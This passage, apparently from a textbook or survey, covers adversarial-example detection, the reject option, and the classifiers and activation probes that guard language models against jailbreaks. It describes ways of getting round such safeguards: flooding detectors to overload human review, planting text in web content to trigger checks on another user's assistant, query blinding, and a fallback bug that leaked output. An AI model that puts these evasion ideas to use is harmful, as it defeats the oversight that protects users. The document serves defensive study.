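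If the detector in the first row caught all 100 attacks, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise only from 0.29% to 0.36%. A low false positive rate therefore matters far more to reviewers than a high detection rate. A reviewer who sees one real attack among 346 alarms may also start approving them without looking closely, and the fallback then fails even when the detector catches an attack.

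### When rejecting an input pays

The decision to withhold an answer is older than research on adversarial perturbations. Statisticians call it the reject option, and the basic rule is usually credited to C. K. Chow's work of 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $c_e$, a rejection costs $c_r$, and a correct answer costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability of the most likely class, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so rejection pays when

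$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 66% probability of being a cat. If an error costs €10 and a human check costs €2, the system should answer only when the probability is above 80%. Answering here would cost €3.40 on average, so the system should ask a person. If the check costs €5, the threshold falls to 50% and the system should answer.

Later work, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), treats the same choice as a trade-off between the share of inputs a system answers and its error rate on those inputs. A system that answers only the easy cases can have a very low error rate.

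The rule assumes that the probabilities are right on average. Of the photographs to which the network assigns a 66% probability of "cat", about 66% should show cats. This can hold for ordinary photographs, but an attacker selects inputs for which it fails. An attack that continues well past the decision boundary may make the network assign a 99% probability of "dog" to a photograph of a cat. The rule then puts the expected cost of answering at €0.10 and accepts the image. Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure failed in the same way.

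Uncertain and manipulated inputs also need different fallbacks. A blurred photograph may be as hard for a person to classify as for the network, so the best response is often to ask for a clearer one. If the photograph was manipulated, asking for a new one would only give the attacker another attempt. Human review is a better fallback in that case, because a manipulated photograph of a cat still looks like an ordinary cat to a person.

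A detector needs a version of the rule based on the probability that an input is an attack. Suppose that a review costs one unit, the reviewer is always right, and an attack that gets through costs $A$ units. With the 28% detector, one in 346 flagged inputs is an attack, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if $A$ is greater than 346. The 71,947 unflagged inputs still include 19 attacks, or one in 3,787. If $A is greater than 3,787$, reviewing every input is worthwhile and the detector is unnecessary.

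The 28% detector is therefore useful only when an attack costs between 346 and 3,787 times as much as a review. For a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the range is 13 to about 5,200. This partly supports Metzen and colleagues, because even a poor detector can be worth having when attacks do great harm and reviews are cheap.

However, these break-even points hold only if attackers don't react. If attacks become ten times as common, the lower limit of 346 falls to 35. If attackers learn to evade the detector, $t$ falls towards zero and reviewers see only clean inputs, so review is a waste at any value of $A$.

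### Attackers who want to be flagged

An attacker may also exploit rejection by setting off the detector on purpose. This is easier than evading it, because the attacker only has to raise the detector's score rather than fool both the classifier and the detector. The perturbation need not be subtle, and simple attacks work well because detectors catch nearly all of them.

Suppose the system with a 1% false positive rate has reviewers who can handle 1,500 inputs a day, more than the usual 1,080 alarms. An attacker submits 10,000 images altered with a simple attack, and the detector flags 99% of them. The queue grows to 10,980, and the reviewers can check only about 14% of it. If they pick at random, they see 11 of the 81 flagged attacks that they would normally have caught. If the system accepts unreviewed inputs, the other 70 get through. If it blocks unreviewed inputs, around 860 honest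 users have to wait. A detector that caught fewer of the simple attacks would have added fewer inputs to the queue.

The operator can limit the number of submissions per account or charge for them. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of Anthropic's Claude language models, the company bills users for some kinds of request even if its safety checks stop the request before the model produces any output. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and the charge also makes flooding more expensive. Honest users pay for false alarms too, which is presumably why Anthropic charges only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

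An attacker who can alter what a particular person submits can also deny that person service. With a face-verification system, this might mean tampering with the stored reference picture. It is easier with language models, because they read a lot of material that the user did not write. According to Anthropic's help page, its checks cover web search results, files and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Someone who controls a web page or shared document could in principle add text that triggers the check whenever another person's assistant reads it.

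The usual tests do not measure how vulnerable a defence is to attacks meant to cause rejection. Robust accuracy with detection counts a rejected attack as a success for the defence, even if the attacker wanted the rejection. The guarantee from randomized smoothing does not rule out such attacks either, since an attacker can still make the system abstain.

### Classifiers that guard language models

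Developers of large language models now use detection and rejection routinely, mostly to stop jailbreaks. Their detectors differ from Metzen and colleagues' in what they look for. They flag harmful content, such as help with making chemical weapons, whether or not the user has disguised the request. If the request really is harmful, refusing it is the correct response, so only the false alarms need a fallback. A language model can also decline to answer without crashing into anything. (Consistency training, by contrast, changes how the model itself responds to disguised requests.)

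*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this type. It begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. One rule might permit explaining school chemistry, and another might forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless conversations. Further steps translate or paraphrase these conversations and add known jailbreaks. Two smaller language models then train on the results.

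One of the two classifiers reads the user's prompt. The other reads the model's answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but the system cannot take back what it has already shown.

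Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by inviting 405 people to break it for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. One report looked like a universal jailbreak because of a programming error in the fallback, which let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. A safe fallback therefore needs testing as much as the detector does.

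The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The later version raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported three new designs. The first, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers are recognisable as harmful only when read with the prompt. The second is a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. The third replaces the cascade's small classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations.

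For each design, paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
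| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers have evaded each of these systems at least once, but nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the probe design.

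The clearest result is the reduction in extra compute. The newest design adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, assuming the older design added about 24%, as in 2025. The gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to estimate a rate, and is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as the older design's. The test conditions also changed between rounds.

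Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real requests. Compared with that version, the final design reduced wrongful refusals by about a third at most. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 50 refusals in 100,000 requests. If the system catches nearly all attacks, real attacks of this kind must be rarer than the one in a thousand assumed earlier. If only one request in 100,000 is a real attack, about 2% of refusals are justified and 98% are false alarms. Anthropic can tolerate this because the false alarms affect very few users, most of whom lose only an answer.

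The cascade solves the capacity problem in the same way. During a month of tests on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of conversations, far too many to refuse or have people review. But a flag only triggers a second automatic check, which refused fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations it received. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, with a quick filter for dangerous topics followed by a classifier that needs more compute.

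### Probes on internal activations

A probe takes little compute to run because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. The model produces thousands of activations in each layer for every token it reads or writes, and a linear probe combines these into one score using a learned weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. The probe uses the same idea as the detector subnetwork but is far simpler.

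Training the probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them may go on to a weapon. An ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens at a time, and weight the loss at each position $t$ by

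$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar z_{s}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a position with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, even if the conversation turns harmful later. If a harmless conversation gets a high score anywhere, that position dominates the loss, and training pushes the score down. This suits a system in which one high score is enough to stop an answer.

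On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than either alone. Combining two classifiers that both read the text helped much less.

In similar work at Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with language models that judged the text (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These requests are difficult to detect because defenders and attackers ask very similar questions. The table shows how often each detector flagged harmless prompts and missed attacks.

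| Prompts | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
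| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and some test prompts had over 900,000 tokens of code. A short harmful request has almost no effect on such an average. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the request's score. But a long prompt also has many more chances to score high by accident. One probe that used the highest single scores caught every attack in long prompts, but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

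If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, as in the earlier calculation, the chosen probe would flag 91 of 100 short attacks and about 700 of 99,900 ordinary coding prompts, so around 12% of its alarms would be real. The second row of the table shows that people with legitimate security questions would set off the probe almost ten times as often as ordinary programmers would.

To choose the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. Because ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks, these weights still treat a single missed attack as worse than a single false alarm. A missed attack counts 100 times as much if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and 100,000 times as much if one in a million is. In the overall error, they gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight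 of only 2, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

Their cascade resembles the reject option in that the probe classifies a prompt only when its score is very low or very high, and passes the cases in between to a language model. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The second stage helps when the probe is uncertain, but an attack that gets a confidently low score from the probe never reaches it. Google has put probes of this kind into its public Gemini services.

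### Where a flagged request goes

A system can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes this approach for cybersecurity requests. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and a language model checks what the probe flags. When the system blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead on most interfaces.

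Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills triggered the safeguards so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over the older model. That conclusion holds only while the detector works, and the system card describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

Handing a request to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. By the logic of the reject option, this justifies a lower threshold and more false alarms. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, knowing that it would block some harmless requests. In a guide for developers, Anthropic likewise explains that it tuned the checks on the earlier Fable 5 for robustness first, so they sometimes stop harmless technical work.

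Anthropic uses several fallbacks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, depending on the request and the user's settings. A flagged cybersecurity question normally goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so they can rewrite the message. Requests meant to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from any model. Software that uses the models through Anthropic's API receives only a stop signal, unless its developer has set up a fallback. The fallback model, which is weaker, has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

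Some systems only record the flag. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitored the model's use for cyberattacks but blocked nothing, because only vetted partners had access. Monitoring avoids wrongful refusals, but it protects against misuse only if someone reads the records in time to act.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company expected many false alarms but considered them acceptable because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

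In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one trained on more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. That figure covers both justified and unjustified flags, so it does not give a false positive rate, but most of the reduction presumably came from everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which Anthropic says makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Organisations that do such research can apply for verification for access to models with less restrictive safeguards.

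## Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works against every perturbation up to a distance ε can be turned, without further training, into a classifier that gives the correct class under every perturbation up to ε/2. This limits the advantage a detector gains from not having to work out what an image shows. The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, but researchers can use the theorem to check a detector's reported results against what the best classifiers achieve.

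### Robust accuracy with detection

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which outputs either a class or the symbol ⊥ for rejection. If $d$ measures the distance between two images, the system is robust with detection on an image $x$ with correct class $y$ when

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

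Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images for which this condition holds. Removing the ⊥ gives the condition for ordinary robust accuracy.

Many papers on detectors report only error rates. Tramèr converts these into a lower limit by assuming that no image suffers from two errors at once:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{clean error})$$

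The detector subnetwork that Carlini and Wagner retrained flagged 28% of clean images and missed 19% of attacked ones, and its classifier got about 8.5% of clean images wrong. When the attack ignored the detector, the system therefore handled at least 44.5% of images correctly in both forms, accepting and correctly classifying the clean image and flagging the attacked one. When Carlini and Wagner attacked both networks, that share was close to zero.

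### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it outputs a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the inputs within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and output the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the perturbed image, the predicted class is correct, because the image is within ε of $x$. If the detector rejects it, the search covers inputs up to ε/2 from the perturbed image. By the triangle inequality, all of these are within ε of $x$, so any that the detector accepts is also classified correctly. The search always finds an accepted input, because $x$ is within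 range and the detector accepts it.

If a cat photograph lies at 0 on a line and a dog photograph at 10, a detector that accepts only images within 1 unit of either photograph is robust at ε = 8. When an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 units, from 0 to 8, where the only accepted images are cats. When the attacker moves the cat to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10 and finds only dogs. No other classifier could be robust at distance 6 on both photographs, because the image at 5 would need both labels. Rejection can therefore increase the robust distance by up to a factor of two.

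Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver gets a mixed string and knows that something went wrong. If only one flips, turning 000 into 010, the receiver can recover the message by picking the nearer valid string. If two flip, turning 000 into 110, that rule wrongly gives 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's version, clean images are the valid strings, and the search replaces picking the nearest one.

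### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds, with a condition. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2 of it. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a clean image "cat" and gives every image within ε/2 of it the same label. The system then accepts the clean image. Suppose an attacker moves that image by up to ε. If the system accepted the result as a "dog", everything within ε/2 of the result would also be labelled "dog". But the point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of the clean one, so it is labelled "cat". The system must therefore either reject the attacked image or label it "cat".

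Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, which is too general, because the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. For images with real-valued pixels and an $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ norm, that point is the average of the two images. The three-bit code, where distance is the number of flipped bits, has no such point, since no string lies within 1.5 flips of both 000 and 111. Picking the nearer valid string corrects every error of up to 1.5 flips (in practice, one), but the resulting detector is not robust to three flips, which can turn one valid string into the other. The same problem can arise when the attacker is limited to changing a certain number of pixels. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the converse, states a condition of this kind explicitly. Its theorem requires that three applications of a smaller set of perturbations make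 up the full set.

The first construction preserves clean accuracy, but the second rejects clean images that are too close to a boundary, so the detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. The best network for CIFAR-10 would give a detector that works on at most about 75% of images at 16/255, but its clean accuracy would fall from 93.6% to the same 75%.

Certified classifiers can replace the exhaustive search in the second construction. The system rejects an input unless it can prove that the class stays constant within ε/2. With randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correct at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1, and 19% at a radius of 2. Rejecting every input that lacks a certificate at half the attack distance would give a robust accuracy with detection of 49% at a distance of 1 and 37% at a distance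 of 2, compared with 37% and 19% without detection. This is a substantial gain, although certification is slow.

### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr used the first theorem to examine 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues had a claimed robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The table shows this and six other cases.

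| Detector | Data | Distance ε | Claimed with detection, at ε | Best classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
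| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The most extreme claim comes from Raghuram and colleagues, whose results on MNIST handwritten digits imply a robust accuracy of at least 74% at an $L_2$ distance of 8.9, even under an adaptive attack. Tramèr points out that this distance is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector could identify as adversarial.

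Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. The comparison counts against a paper only if it presents its detector as robust in general, since a claim to catch only the tested attacks is not a claim of a breakthrough. Classifiers have also improved since Tramèr made the comparison. Tramèr used a figure of 55% for ImageNet at an $L_\infty$ distance of 1/255, and the best network now reaches 62% at 4/255, so the smaller gaps on ImageNet may have closed.

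Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, although an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The theorem can show that a claim is implausibly strong, but it can miss a modest claim that is false.

### Does the missing computation matter?

The classifier would take too much computation to run. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, it would have to check $9^{3072}$ 8-bit images, a number with over 2,900 digits. A gradient search could replace the exhaustive one, but it might miss the images the detector accepts. We might therefore have a robust detector and still learn nothing from it about classifiers that people can use.

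Tramèr concedes that the existence of a robust classifier would be unsurprising, since human vision seems to be one. But the theorem constructs a specific classifier that needs no more training data than the detector. No one knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and Tramèr cites evidence that data are the scarcer resource. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, on one artificial task, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so its errors are on new images. The constructed classifier uses its unlimited computation only after training, which presumably helps less than unlimited computation during training.

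This is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof. The distinction between data and computation has also become less clear, because the leading CIFAR-10 networks were trained on 50 million synthetic images, which come from running an image generator rather than collecting more photographs.

Limits that hold for every classifier also imply limits for detectors, because the construction needs no extra data. Tsipras and colleagues showed that on some tasks a classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at a distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have equally low robust accuracy with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, apparently by mistake, since the theorem gives no such limit at that distance.) This reasoning does not extend to limits on computation. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which a robust classifier exists but is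 too hard to learn, and a robust detector for those tasks might still be easy to learn.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) gives a reason to think that computation after training could matter. An attacker has to determine whether any perturbation changes the class, while a designer has to find weights for which none does. Marro and Lombardi prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Even for a single image, the designer's problem belongs to a class that most theorists believe is harder still.

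A defence that runs an attack on each incoming input, as Tramèr's detector does, reverses this order. Running the defence is then NP-hard, and an attacker with a budget larger than the one it checks faces the harder problem. These are worst-case results, so they are weak evidence about typical networks. Marro and Lombardi found that, on small networks, a combination of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the distance to the boundary by only 2% to 5% on average. An approximate version of the detector may therefore work reasonably well, at least on networks of that size.

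Attacking every input still takes considerable computation. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) gave this as one reason to train a network with its own "abstain" class instead.

Palumbo and colleagues accepted the cost and added a second idea, called transduction. Before answering, their system trains on the unlabelled test images themselves, including any that an attacker has altered. It then rejects each image whose class a short PGD attack can change. In theory, the combination can withstand perturbations three times as large as transduction alone can, though the procedure may fail to find a suitable network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report these results:

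| Defence | Robust accuracy (with detection where the system can reject) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% |
| Transduction | 54.1% |
| Transduction with rejection | 73.9% |

It is unclear how much rejection adds on its own. In another of their experiments, an adversarially trained network with rejection scored only 45.8% under their strongest attack, hardly better than without rejection. They also note that 73.9% is below the 79% that Tramèr's theorem allows. That limit is only what the best classifier of the time achieved at 4/255, so staying below it makes the result plausible but doesn't show that the attack was strong enough.

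### Patches, secrecy and repeated queries

The theorem does not apply to some attacks, such as adversarial patches. A patch, which could be a printed sticker, can change a few neighbouring pixels by any amount, and its size is the area it covers. This measure violates the triangle inequality, because two small patches in opposite corners of a photograph are each a small change, but no single small patch covers both. The search in Tramèr's construction could add a second patch to the attacker's, and the detector's guarantee does not extend to images with two. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

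The theorem also covers every perturbation that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Real attackers may be able to query a system with images but not see its weights. A detector could be robust against them despite having errors that they cannot find. The proof then fails, because the classifier's exhaustive search might find one of those errors and output the wrong class. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) describes a server that may abstain, and uses proof techniques from cryptography to guarantee that an attacker who can only send queries will almost never cause a misclassification. This guarantee depends on limiting the attacker's access, whereas Tramèr's condition does not.

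An attacker without the weights often has to send many nearly identical images to find out which changes help. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting these queries instead of the finished image. The system stores past queries and looks for series that seem to be part of an attack. Tramèr's theorem does not apply, since the detector's decision depends on earlier queries as well as the current image. Chen and colleagues expected this approach to give defenders a much-needed advantage, but they also introduced query blinding, which evades the system by disguising the queries so that it does not recognise the series.

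Later research has found the false alarms hard to avoid. If the system flags only queries that are almost identical to earlier ones, attackers can make theirs less alike, but a looser criterion also flags honest users who send similar pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these systems. A year later, *AdvQDet* (2024) still described the trade-off in all existing methods as poor and proposed a new way of training the network that compares queries. A query history also does little against an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute network and submits it once.

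### Certified detectors

A certified detector comes with a proof that it works against perturbations up to a stated size. Sheikholeslami, Rezaabad and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with an extra abstain class and proved its robustness with interval bounds. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, one can calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer can take, then do the same for the next layer, and so on. A unit that computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The bounds become looser with every layer because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on one another.

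With $z_y$ as the logit of the correct class, $z_a$ that of the abstain class and $z_k$ that of a wrong class, the proof must show for every $k$ that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \max\left(z_y - z_k,\; z_a - z_k\right) \ge 0$$

At each point, at least one of the correct class and the abstain class must score higher than the wrong class, but it need not be the same one at every point. This condition is easier to meet than the one for a plain classifier, where the correct class must score higher everywhere.

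On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy was 37% at 8/255 with detection, and 39% at 4/255 for the certified classifier Tramèr chose for comparison. At twice these distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results closely fit the factor of two, but there are only two pairs of them. Tramèr also cautions that the theorem means less for certified systems, since computation helps with proofs. Given enough time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted image.

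Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, added more abstain classes, on the theory that a single one cannot cover all the different adversarial images. Small CIFAR-10 networks did best with four abstain classes and did worse with ten than with one, because several classes caught the same images. Adding a penalty on idle classes fixed this. Baharlouei and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single abstain class.

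Clean accuracy remained low, however. On CIFAR-10, their network trained for perturbations of 8/255 misclassified 56.4% of clean images, compared with 49.8% for a PGD-trained network. PGD attacks succeeded 60.3% of the time against their network and 68.5% of the time against the PGD-trained one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, avoid retraining the classifier. They use its Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. Let $q$ be the lead of the highest logit over the runner-up. To turn a cat into a dog, an attacker has to remove the cat's lead $q(x)$ and build up a lead $q(\hat{x})$ for the dog. For a perturbation δ measured in $L_2$, this gives

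$$q(x) + q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\delta\|_2$$

A successful attack with a small budget therefore leaves the wrong class with a small lead. A system that rejects every input with a lead of at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ catches all such attacks. Zhang and colleagues require a certified detector to catch every successful attack, even one that starts from a clean image that the system would reject anyway. Robust accuracy with detection does not require this, so half the threshold would be enough. If the clean and attacked images both had leads above half the threshold, the two leads would add up to more than $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, which is the most that a successful attack allows.

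The guarantee does not cover false positives. Nobody can compute a useful value of $L$ for an ordinary network, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting detectors rejected every attack tried within the budget, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of these rejections. Checking whether the proof covers a given input requires the clean original, which is available in an experiment but not while the system is in use.

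At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images, so its robust accuracy with detection is at most 6.4%. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this false positive rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On ImageNet, the false positive rate was only 3.6%, but the budget was 0.1, enough to change about 650 pixel values in a photograph by one brightness level each.
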